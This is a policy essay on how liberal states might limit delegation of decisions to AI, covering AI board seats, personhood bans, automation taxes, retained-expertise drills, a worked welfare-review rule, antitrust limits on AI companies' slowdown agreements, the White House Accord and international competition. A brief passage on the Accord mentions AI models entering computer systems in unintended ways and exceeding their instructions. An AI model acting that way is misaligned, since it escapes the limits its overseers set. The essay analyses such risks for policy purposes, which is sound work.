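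Kazakhstan's government ignored a similar rule. Its company law allows only natural persons on a board, yet the state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave a seat to an AI system called SKAI. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights. The fund defended the appointment by citing a special law that governs the fund. But that law sets no criteria for directors and leaves the general rule in place, according to Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors*. A 2026 filing published by HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, lists six people on the board besides SKAI, which sits "on a pilot basis". If SKAI has a full vote, it would decide any question on which the other six split evenly.

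In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court considered the appointment of Diella, the AI system that the prime minister had named as a minister. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court rejected the challenge, mainly because the 39 opposition lawmakers had no standing and the decrees were not open to review. The judges added that AI cannot transfer or replace public powers or accountability. They did not examine who actually decides on public contracts, so it is unclear what this principle forbids.

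Daeenabi argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that American companies should be free to add AI directors to human ones, partly on grounds of freedom of contract. Shareholders who dislike the idea could invest elsewhere, but employees, creditors and customers are also affected and have no vote on the board. Delaware's complete ban may fail the fourth condition, because a law requiring a human majority on every board would be milder and would still let people outvote the AI directors. The ban easily meets the other four conditions.

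Legislators can also reserve particular decisions for humans, rather than whole offices. An Oklahoma law signed in May 2026 forbids schools to use AI as the primary basis for grading pupils or holding them back a year, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. California now prohibits lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Such rules are better than rules about job titles because they apply when somebody's interests are at stake. But they also encourage nominal oversight, so they need some test of what the person contributes.

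### Legal personhood and property

Four American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, as a company can. Idaho passed the first in 2022. North Dakota followed in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023) and Utah in 2024. Tennessee enacted its law in April 2026, after votes of 93–2 and 26–6 (FastDemocracy, a site that tracks bills).

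AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills to ban AI personhood. Oklahoma's bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate. Ohio's bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". It was still in committee in spring 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469*.

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, as well as in land, plants and the weather. The sponsors of a Tennessee bill were more directly concerned with AI. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI systems as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office.

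These laws bind courts and other public bodies, so nobody has to watch private citizens. They take almost nothing from anyone at present, because AI systems have no legal rights to lose. But they leave our insurer free to let AI run its whole business. As AI Frontiers points out, they do not address whether systems that are not legal persons may run a company, which is one. Delaware's rule on directors partly prevents this, but an American limited liability company needs no board. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that such a company could bind itself to follow a program's decisions. Personhood would matter more in Britain, where an AI system that became a legal person might qualify for the board seats that need not go to humans.

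It is uncertain whether denying AI systems legal personhood makes people safer. An AI system that owned property could build up wealth and political influence, and if AI systems could vote, a company could create any number of voters by copying one. But if a future system harms somebody and no person is clearly at fault, a court might want to seize the system's own assets. A narrower law could bar AI systems from voting, holding public office and owning property, and leave other questions open. Banks and land registries could enforce the property rule when they check customers' identities. Someone could evade the rule by owning property in name only and always following an AI system's instructions, but he would remain liable for the results.

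The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the state laws or bills expires or requires a review. It suggests a ten-year limit, which would keep the ban in force but make legislators reconsider it as the science develops. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, calls Utah's law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The group argues that the legislature has taken over a question that judges should decide, and its case was still pending in June 2026. If the group is right, the law has a problem under the second condition, which depends on independent courts.

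### Taxes and subsidies

In the earlier example of ten firms, an automation tax of £12,600 a year per job led each firm to automate only 350 of its 1,000 jobs. The tax would raise £44.1 million a year. The government could get the same result by paying firms £12,600 a year for each job they kept, because a firm would lose the payment whenever it automated another job. But paying for the 6,500 remaining jobs would cost the government £81.9 million a year.

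Inspectors would struggle to assess the tax from company accounts, because accounts do not list automated tasks. Payroll records would show that an insurer had dismissed forty underwriters, but not that a new insurer had automated the work from the start, so the new firm would escape the tax and undercut the old one. Taxing revenue from AI would be simpler, but it would miss companies that build systems for their own use, and it would tax software that helps underwriters as heavily as software that replaces them. If officials instead drew up a list of taxable tasks, companies would lobby for exemptions, and the tax would soon have trouble meeting the second condition, that rules be general.

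The tax does well on the fourth condition because, like the American overtime rule, it lets firms with the most to gain carry on. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments tax and regulate human work heavily and AI hardly at all. A British employer pays national insurance of 15% on the part of a salary above £5,000, or £5,250 for a £40,000 job, but pays no such charge on software that does the same work. Removing that charge would be a milder step than the tax. It would cover part of the £12,600 and would not require the state to define an automated task.

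Subsidies are the easiest of these measures for a liberal state to justify, since they forbid nothing and officials need to check only applicants. Employers would cheat by claiming for jobs they would have kept anyway. The government may also end up paying for underwriters who have little to do, like Arkansas's third brakeman.

A liberal state could pay for public participation directly. Sorota describes Ireland's citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations. One of them led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. The assemblies are expensive and small, but AI could lower the cost by translating, transcribing and summarising. In Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers used AI to record and analyse a civic assembly on youth homelessness. Assemblies give people influence over decisions, which a wage subsidy does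 not, but a government can ignore their recommendations.

### Keeping the ability to take work back

When an insurer dismisses its last underwriter, it loses her judgment and has nobody left to train a successor. People may also stop learning the trade before AI takes it over. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which would make the replacement more likely.

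A law could let an insurer automate every decision but require it to keep enough skilled staff to resume the work. Since January 2025, EU rules on digital resilience have imposed a related duty on banks and insurers, which must have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers they depend on for critical functions. But a firm can satisfy those rules by moving to another supplier, so one AI system may replace another.

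The best way to check the duty would be an unannounced drill. A regulator could switch off the system for a random batch of files and see whether the staff can decide them properly within a week. Insurers would be tempted to hire the same few retired underwriters, and they would all need those people at once if a widely used system failed. The regulator would therefore have to count each underwriter toward only one insurer's staff.

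Sahoo (2026) similarly argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that government officials who no longer deliberate lose the ability to, and that an institution under pressure will rarely rebuild it. With weaker safeguards such as a right to contest decisions, his simulation puts an irreversible loss of capacity 25 to 35 years away, instead of 15 to 20. These dates depend on assumed rates of decay that nobody has measured, so they are not a forecast.

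Some of Sahoo's remedies would fit our five conditions badly. He wants budgets for long-term work that only a supermajority could change, which would make it harder for voters to undo a mistake. He also proposes restrictions on companies' political speech, which would directly violate the fifth condition. A simple duty to keep skilled staff avoids both problems and is milder than a ban on automation. It also addresses what would make disempowerment permanent, the loss of any means of reversing it. The duty is easiest to justify for services such as benefits, hospitals and payments, where a failure would hurt many people. The third condition would be harder to meet for a small insurer whose customers could switch to another.

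### What individuals hand over

When a government agency stops a family's benefit, the decision affects other people and leaves a record. When the mother in that family asks a chatbot whether to appeal, she is deciding about her own affairs, and the only record may be a private conversation. Enforcing a law against delegating that decision would require someone to read the conversation, and perhaps to ask her whether she had already made up her mind before she consulted the chatbot.

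Conversations with AI can be more revealing than a list of websites, since people explain their illnesses, debts and marriages to get useful advice. A filter for forbidden delegation would have to scan all these conversations. To find people who let AI choose their vote, for example, it would have to identify everyone who discussed an election. A determined user could avoid the filter, because some capable models are free to download and run on a home computer. The government could then give up on those users, in which case the law would achieve little, or start inspecting their computers, in which case it would fail the fifth condition.

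The state can still regulate the product. In October 2026, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features, such as encouraging self-harm, in companion chatbots used by children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state attorney general can sue developers and that penalties may include shutting down the chatbot. An investigator can test such a product by posing as a child, without reading any real child's messages. But according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the law requires companies to check ages by several methods, at least one of which must work without government identification, and to delete the data afterwards. Adults therefore lose some privacy, as they did under Australia's social media law.

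The line between institutional and personal delegation is not always obvious. A landlord who lets AI choose tenants is an individual, but he is deciding where someone else lives, and a rejected applicant can complain, so the law should treat him like an institution. Jurors also exercise power over another person, and courts already forbid them to do their own research. A voter affects others too, but the secret ballot makes it impossible to check how she decided, and a liberal state should not try. California's new rule that comments at local government meetings must come from real people is consistent with this distinction. It keeps bots out of a public proceeding without requiring anyone to ask how a resident prepared her speech.

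Personal delegation that cannot be undone may deserve an exception. Suppose a 25-year-old man signs a contract giving an AI system control of his savings for life, with no right to cancel. Mill's exception for irrevocable promises could cover this contract, and refusing to enforce it requires no surveillance. He can keep the arrangement for as long as he likes, and a court would get involved only if he wants to leave and the company sues.

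Illness makes the exception harder to apply. In England, people can sign a lasting power of attorney that names somebody to manage their affairs if they lose the mental capacity to do so. They can revoke it while they have capacity, but they depend on it most after losing capacity, when they can no longer revoke it. The law requires the attorney to be an adult or, for property, a trust company. Someone whose only relative can't be trusted with money might reasonably prefer an AI system. A liberal state could allow that if another person or a court could remove the system.

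Cancelling a contract cannot reverse other losses. An AI agent might sell its user's house while he is asleep. A rule could require the bank or land registry to take precautions, for example by waiting two days and confirming the sale with him. But a man who has used AI for every letter since childhood may be unable to write one, although he never promised to keep using it. Schools can teach children to write, but the state cannot make adults practise without supervising their private lives. The exception therefore covers only agreements and transfers that pass through a court, bank or registry.

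### The measures compared

| Measure | Choice it changes | Whom officials watch | Likely evasion | Hardest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offices and decisions reserved for people** | Who may hold a post or decide a case | Companies and public bodies | A person signs whatever AI proposes | Fourth (milder means) |
| **No personhood or property for AI** | What public bodies and banks recognise | Courts, banks and registries | A human owner acts as a front | Fourth |
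| **Automation tax** | How many tasks a firm automates | Firms' accounts | New firms never create the jobs | Second (general rules) |
| **Subsidies for human participation** | Whether to employ or consult people | Applicants for the money | Claims for jobs that were safe anyway | None, but they are costly |
| **Duty to keep skilled staff** | Whether to dismiss the last experts | Firms and agencies, through drills | Several firms share the same experts | Third (protecting others) |
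| **Limits on individuals** | What people ask AI to do for them | Potentially everyone | Private systems on home computers | Fifth (surveillance) |

### A rule for stopping welfare benefits

The best candidate for a binding rule is a decision that an institution makes about someone with little power to resist it. Suppose a country pays £150 a week to a million households, and the agency in charge uses AI to find people who no longer qualify. After the Dutch scandal, its parliament passes this law:

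1. The agency may stop a person's benefit against her wishes only if a named official has decided to stop it.
2. The official must examine the evidence and record a provisional view before seeing any automated recommendation, and must give reasons for the final decision.
3. No official may decide more than eight such cases in a day.
4. The agency must keep paying until the official has decided and, if the person appeals, until a tribunal has ruled.
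5. This law expires after five years unless parliament renews it.

A person has to be involved only when a refusal is contested, so the software may still award a benefit at once, or end one when a claimant reports that she has found a job.

An official who spends 45 minutes on each case can decide eight in a six-hour day, or 1,760 in a year of 220 working days. If the system recommends stopping 50,000 benefits a year, the agency needs at least 29 officials. If it hires 30, plus 10 managers, trainers and staff to cover absences, the 40 people cost £2.4 million a year at £60,000 each, or £48 a case. The law needs the daily limit because the agency could otherwise allow only four minutes for each file and have three officials do the work.

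Delay costs more than salaries. Suppose 4% of the recommendations are wrong and the other 48,000 households should lose the benefit. If the official takes a week longer than the software, these households receive another £7.2 million. If 5,000 people appeal and wait eight weeks for a ruling, their payments add at most £6 million. The whole rule then costs at most £15.6 million a year, or 0.2% of the £7.8 billion the agency pays out.

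Each year an independent auditor reinvestigates a random sample of 400 of the 50,000 decisions, partly by talking to the families. If 10% of the sampled decisions are inadequate, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%. This is accurate enough to judge the agency but not individual officials, since the sample contains only about 13 decisions from each.

To test individuals, the auditor slips 20 invented files a year into each official's work, all about families who should keep their benefit. An official must recognise at least 12 of them to pass. Someone who usually spots four in five such cases would fail in about 1% of years, while someone who spots only two in five would fail in about 94%. Officials who fail get training or other work. They are not fined, because fear of a fine might lead officials to stop ending benefits altogether. The auditor should see only officials' case records,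 since protecting human judgment does not justify filming people at their desks.

The agency saves £48 whenever it skips a proper review, and the auditor examines only one case in 125. If the agency paid a penalty only for the inadequate decisions in the sample, each penalty would have to exceed £6,000 to deter it. Parliament can instead apply the sample's failure rate to all the cases. If 10% of the sampled decisions are inadequate, the agency pays £100 for each of an estimated 5,000 inadequate decisions overall. The total of £500,000 goes into a fund that gives claimants legal help. Because this only moves public money around, the head of the agency must also explain a failed audit to parliament in public. Any termination without a valid decision is void, and the family gets its money back.

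The family receives the official's reasons and the evidence, and can appeal to a tribunal with a human judge. The file shows who decided, but the letter may use a staff number instead of a name to protect the official from harassment.

A milder law would let the software stop the benefit but give families a human review on request, and payments would continue during the review. It would cost less, since many people would not ask. But if officials catch four in five errors under the stricter law, more than four in five wronged families would have to request a review for the milder law to protect as many. Parliament could test whether the milder law works as well by using it in half of the country's regions for the first five years. If it does, the stricter law would fail the fourth condition and should expire. The stricter law does well on the other four conditions, since parliament can repeal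 it, courts can review it, it protects people from the state, and auditors enforce it using files the agency already holds.

### What people say they want

Surveys show wide support for regulating AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In another 2025 survey, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The Future of Life Institute, which ran that survey, campaigns for such limits.

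Neither question asked people to give up anything, and respondents could reasonably expect the burden of slower development to fall on AI companies. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about AI in their own lives. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, yet 73% were willing to let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives, which is different from wanting the law to forbid a choice.

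The people a rule would bind may support it less than the public does. The executives in Peck's survey who trusted AI over themselves might well oppose it, just as most Australian teenagers preferred time limits to a ban. The large majorities for Tennessee's personhood law are weak evidence of support for limits on delegation, because that law took nothing from any voter. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found virtually no organised opposition to bills like it in any state.

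A better survey would copy the experiment with American students and TikTok. Researchers could ask underwriting managers how much their firm would pay to keep human underwriters if its rivals automated, and then how much it would pay for a law requiring every firm, including theirs, to keep them. If most offered nothing for the law, there would be no evidence that they wanted it, and it would have to be justified as protecting other people. The benefits rule doesn't depend on such answers, because it restricts an agency for the sake of the families the agency pays. The agency's preference for automation is therefore no objection to the rule.

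### Objections

Some claimants might prefer a quick answer from a machine, and making them wait for an official could seem paternalistic. The rule avoids most of this problem because software can still approve them immediately. If Parliament let people waive their right to a human decision, the right would offer little protection, because the agency writes the application form and could put the waiver on the first page, where an applicant who needs money this week would sign it.

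A more serious objection is that limits on AI can hurt patients and the poor. A law that allowed only doctors to diagnose would not help someone who has no doctor, and California's rule on legal work could keep a cheap service from a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer. Human review can also add mistakes where the machine is more accurate. Under the benefits rule, those mistakes mostly favour the family, because an official can stop a termination but cannot start one. If officials overrule 2% of the 48,000 correct recommendations, 960 households keep the benefit until the next check, at a cost of about £3.7 million after six months. In medicine, overruling the machine is not similarly safe, because a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis can kill the patient. Legislators should therefore reserve a medical decision for doctors only if trials show that doctors improve it, or if the decision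 is to refuse care, as with insurance claims.

Established firms and professions may support restrictions because they keep competitors out. California's lawyers gain from a rule that requires lawyers to do legal work, whatever its other merits. A duty to keep skilled staff could have a similar effect. Five standby underwriters at £80,000 each cost £400,000, which is 4% of income for an insurer that takes in £10 million a year and 0.04% for one that takes in £1 billion. The regulator could exempt small firms, but the exemption would apply even when many of them rely on the same AI system. It might instead let them pay jointly for a larger team.

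In an emergency, a government might suspend these limits or go far beyond them. In a recession the number of contested benefits might double, and the agency would need 57 officials instead of 29. Ministers would then want to suspend the daily limit, perhaps permanently. The law could let them do so for thirty days while payments continued, and require a vote in parliament for any longer period. After an AI disaster, a government might also give itself broad powers over private use of AI and keep them once the danger had passed. Expiry dates help, but don't guarantee that a power will end. Congress attached them to American surveillance powers after 2001 and renewed many of those powers several times, although a few lapsed in 2020 when its members could not agree. Powers over private conversations are especially hard to remove, because a government that reads its opponents' messages has an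 advantage in any later vote on whether to keep those powers.

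## Coordination among companies and among countries

The proposed rule on stopping welfare benefits binds an agency that has no competitors, but insurers compete with each other, and some may escape a limit on delegation by refusing to join an agreement or by operating from abroad. If those insurers can take customers from the ones that follow the limit, it will not last.

### When rivals agree to hold back

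Insurers that all wanted to keep human underwriters might agree among themselves to do so, but the agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal without further inquiry. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

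Safety does not easily count as such a benefit. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had chosen competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under this law in September 2026, on behalf of paying customers across the United States. Less than a week earlier, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve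 their products more slowly than they would under competition, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead anyway shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask whether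 a safety agreement is lawful.

The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The companies can answer that endorsing the same policy in public is not the same as making a deal. But that answer is weaker because OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

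An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Some senators tried to attach one to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much more than Amodei's narrow waiver, and by calling the request "moat-digging" the administration implied that the companies wanted to keep out competitors.

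Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A favorable letter would reassure companies about a government challenge but would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

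The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. For example, since 1984 American companies that notify the government of a joint research venture have faced only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if a court finds that the venture broke the law. This could help companies that study safety together, but it would not cover a promise to slow down, because such a promise is not research.

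### From the pace of development to the use of AI

The lawsuit is about how quickly four companies improve the systems they sell, not whether a bank or a hospital may hand its decisions to those systems. But competition law would also apply to banks that agreed to keep human loan officers, since they would be agreeing not to compete by cutting a particular cost. American insurers have a partial exemption, while British and European law allows some restrictive agreements if consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

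A Dutch case shows how an authority might measure those benefits. Supermarkets and poultry producers planned to stop selling the cheapest factory-farmed chicken. The competition authority estimated that consumers would be willing to pay €0.82 more per kilogram for the improvements, but that the plan would cost them €1.46 more. It concluded in 2015 that the plan restricted competition without enough benefit to consumers. Supermarkets later raised their standards separately, and the authority found that the new standards exceeded those in the original plan.

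Suppose keeping underwriters adds £30 to the price of an insurance policy. If customers value a human decision at £18, an agreement among insurers to keep underwriters would fail the Dutch test. If they value it at £40, any insurer can keep its underwriters, charge £30 more and attract customers without an agreement. Insurers therefore need an agreement mainly when the benefit goes to people other than their customers, such as members of the public who want humans to keep their influence over important institutions.

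A competition authority is badly placed to judge a benefit of that kind, and the insurers should not judge it themselves, because they could use it as an excuse to raise prices. A legislature can weigh it, and customers can vote for the legislature's members. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, and insurers that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. Competition law thus makes private restraint difficult but allows a binding rule, which fits the first of the five conditions.

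### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

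1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any risk that they help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The Accord set no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

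The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks its promise risks bad publicity and perhaps a stricter law, since the signatories accepted that legislating the measures might eventually make sense. Developers that did not sign, including Microsoft and every Chinese company, have made no such promise.

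The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature does not exempt those meetings from competition law. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval could not make an illegal agreement lawful.

The Accord does almost nothing to limit delegation. It concerns whether models are safe, so a bank could still replace all its loan officers with a model that had passed every audit. The signatories promised to prevent models from entering computer systems in unintended ways, but that promise covers AI that exceeds its instructions, not work that people hand over willingly.

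### The claim that states must delegate to compete

Even a binding national rule does not apply to foreign competitors, so some people argue that limiting delegation is too dangerous for a state. On this view, a country that lets AI run its factories, ministries and armed forces will produce more, decide faster, and use the extra wealth to buy more weapons. Countries that keep people in charge must eventually copy it or submit to it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes a similar argument about AI development, that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down.

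The claim is strongest in defence. Suppose a ship detects missiles 25 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in about 83 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only eight in that time. An enemy that fires forty missiles will sink the ship unless software can fire without her approval. A navy that insisted on individual approval would lose to one that did not, and treaty partners could not easily check which rule a ship was following.

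But few military decisions are so urgent. Officers have longer to choose a target for next week, and governments have months to decide whether to go to war. Delegating these decisions could also be dangerous, since two automated forces could escalate a minor clash before anyone intervened. Rivals can sometimes recognize this danger, as when President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification, but neither country gave up much by making it.

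Traded goods are the next strongest case. If automated management lets a foreign factory sell a washing machine for £280 that costs £300 to make at home, the domestic manufacturer will lose customers. The danger is smaller for a whole country, because a country does not go bankrupt when its factories are less efficient than foreign ones. Its currency may fall and its people will be poorer than they could have been, but it will go on exporting the things it makes relatively well. A country can bear that loss unless it becomes large enough to affect defence.

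The claim is weakest for courts, welfare offices and most local services. A family that loses its benefits cannot apply to a faster office in another country. Suppose these services cost 2% of national income and full delegation would halve the cost. A country that refuses would give up 1% of its income each year. That loss does not compound, whereas the loss from growing one percentage point more slowly does. Even if AI did the work for free, the country would lose only 2% a year by refusing. Slow courts can also discourage investment, so the true cost may be higher, but the government could hire more judges.

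Some services fall in between. Large companies can settle contract disputes in London or Singapore, so commercial courts do compete. Insurers can cover factories in other countries, although they usually need a local licence. A government should therefore ask whether foreign competitors can take over the particular work it wants to reserve for people.

### Holding a limit alone

A country can apply its rule to everyone who sells there, wherever the seller is based. If the law requires a human underwriter to make every decision to refuse cover, the regulator can require foreign insurers to follow the same rule and open their files on local customers, and can withdraw the licence of any that don't. The EU's AI Act already covers some foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their systems. Applying the rule to foreign insurers protects domestic ones when they compete at home but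 not abroad. Parliament could let domestic insurers automate decisions about foreign customers. That exception would make sense if the law aimed to protect local applicants, but it could defeat a law meant to preserve underwriting skills.

Market-access rules work best for services, because the regulator can inspect the decision itself. They are harder to apply to goods, because a washing machine looks the same whether a person or an AI system managed the factory. World trade rules do give countries some room to regulate how foreign goods are made. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. They had rejected an earlier version because the United States applied it too rigidly and treated some countries better than others.

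The other way to protect domestic producers is a charge at the border. The EU charges importers of steel, cement and several other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A country with an automation tax could copy this. At the £12,600 per job used earlier, a foreign factory that had automated ten jobs and made 10,000 washing machines a year would owe £12.60 on each machine.

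Border charges seem much less promising for delegation than for carbon. The charge would be easy to calculate, but customs officials would have to count the jobs automated in a factory on another continent, and such jobs are hard enough to count at home. Engineers can measure the carbon from a furnace, but officials assessing automation would end up guessing, and domestic manufacturers would press them for high estimates.

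States could also limit delegation by treaty. The treaty banning nuclear tests must be ratified by 44 named states before it takes effect, so it depends on particular countries, as did the conditional promises attached to the 1919 hours convention. Several of the 44 have refused, and the treaty is still not in force. The 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed ratification by only eleven states, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join, and eventually every country did.

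A treaty on AI in insurance could take effect once states with, say, 60% of the market had ratified it, though the right threshold depends on how large a coalition is viable. Members would then refuse licences to insurers that broke the treaty's rules. The ozone treaty had advantages that this one would lack, since a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and soon had substitutes to sell.

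A treaty on delegation would also be harder to verify than one on AI development. Inspectors enforcing limits on development can look for large data centres and count their chips. But the same chips can be used for both permitted and forbidden delegation, so inspectors would have to examine how institutions make decisions. Governments might accept outside audits of their welfare offices, but they are very unlikely to accept audits of their air defences. A treaty would therefore be easiest to verify in areas such as welfare, where competition between states matters least.

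### Rivalry as a justification

The competitive argument is much stronger for some tasks than for others, so politicians can misuse it by applying it to everything. Huamani notes that the Trump administration wants American companies to outpace Chinese ones. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the administration's AI strategy, says the strategy encourages innovation by removing regulations and ties funding to each state's "AI climate". Competition with China may be a reason to build data centres quickly, but not to withhold money from a state because its officials must review a decision to stop someone's benefits.

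Exemptions for national security can spread in the same way. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which is sensible because the competitive argument is so strong there. But a ministry could describe border checks or benefit fraud investigations as security work to escape the rules where people most need them. Legislators can reduce this risk by exempting specific tasks, such as missile defence, instead of whole departments.

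A government could also use rivalry to justify taking control of AI, for example by seizing data centres or reading private conversations to find foreign agents. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike, saying the armed forces needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him that power and had provided other ways to deal with strikes.

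Courts may find a similar claim about AI harder to check, because the evidence about a rival's systems will often be secret and judges tend to defer to governments on security. Ministers should at least have to show that evidence to judges and to a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition. Otherwise ministers could claim a foreign rival was ahead whenever they wanted to remove a limit on their own delegation to AI or extend their control over everyone else's.
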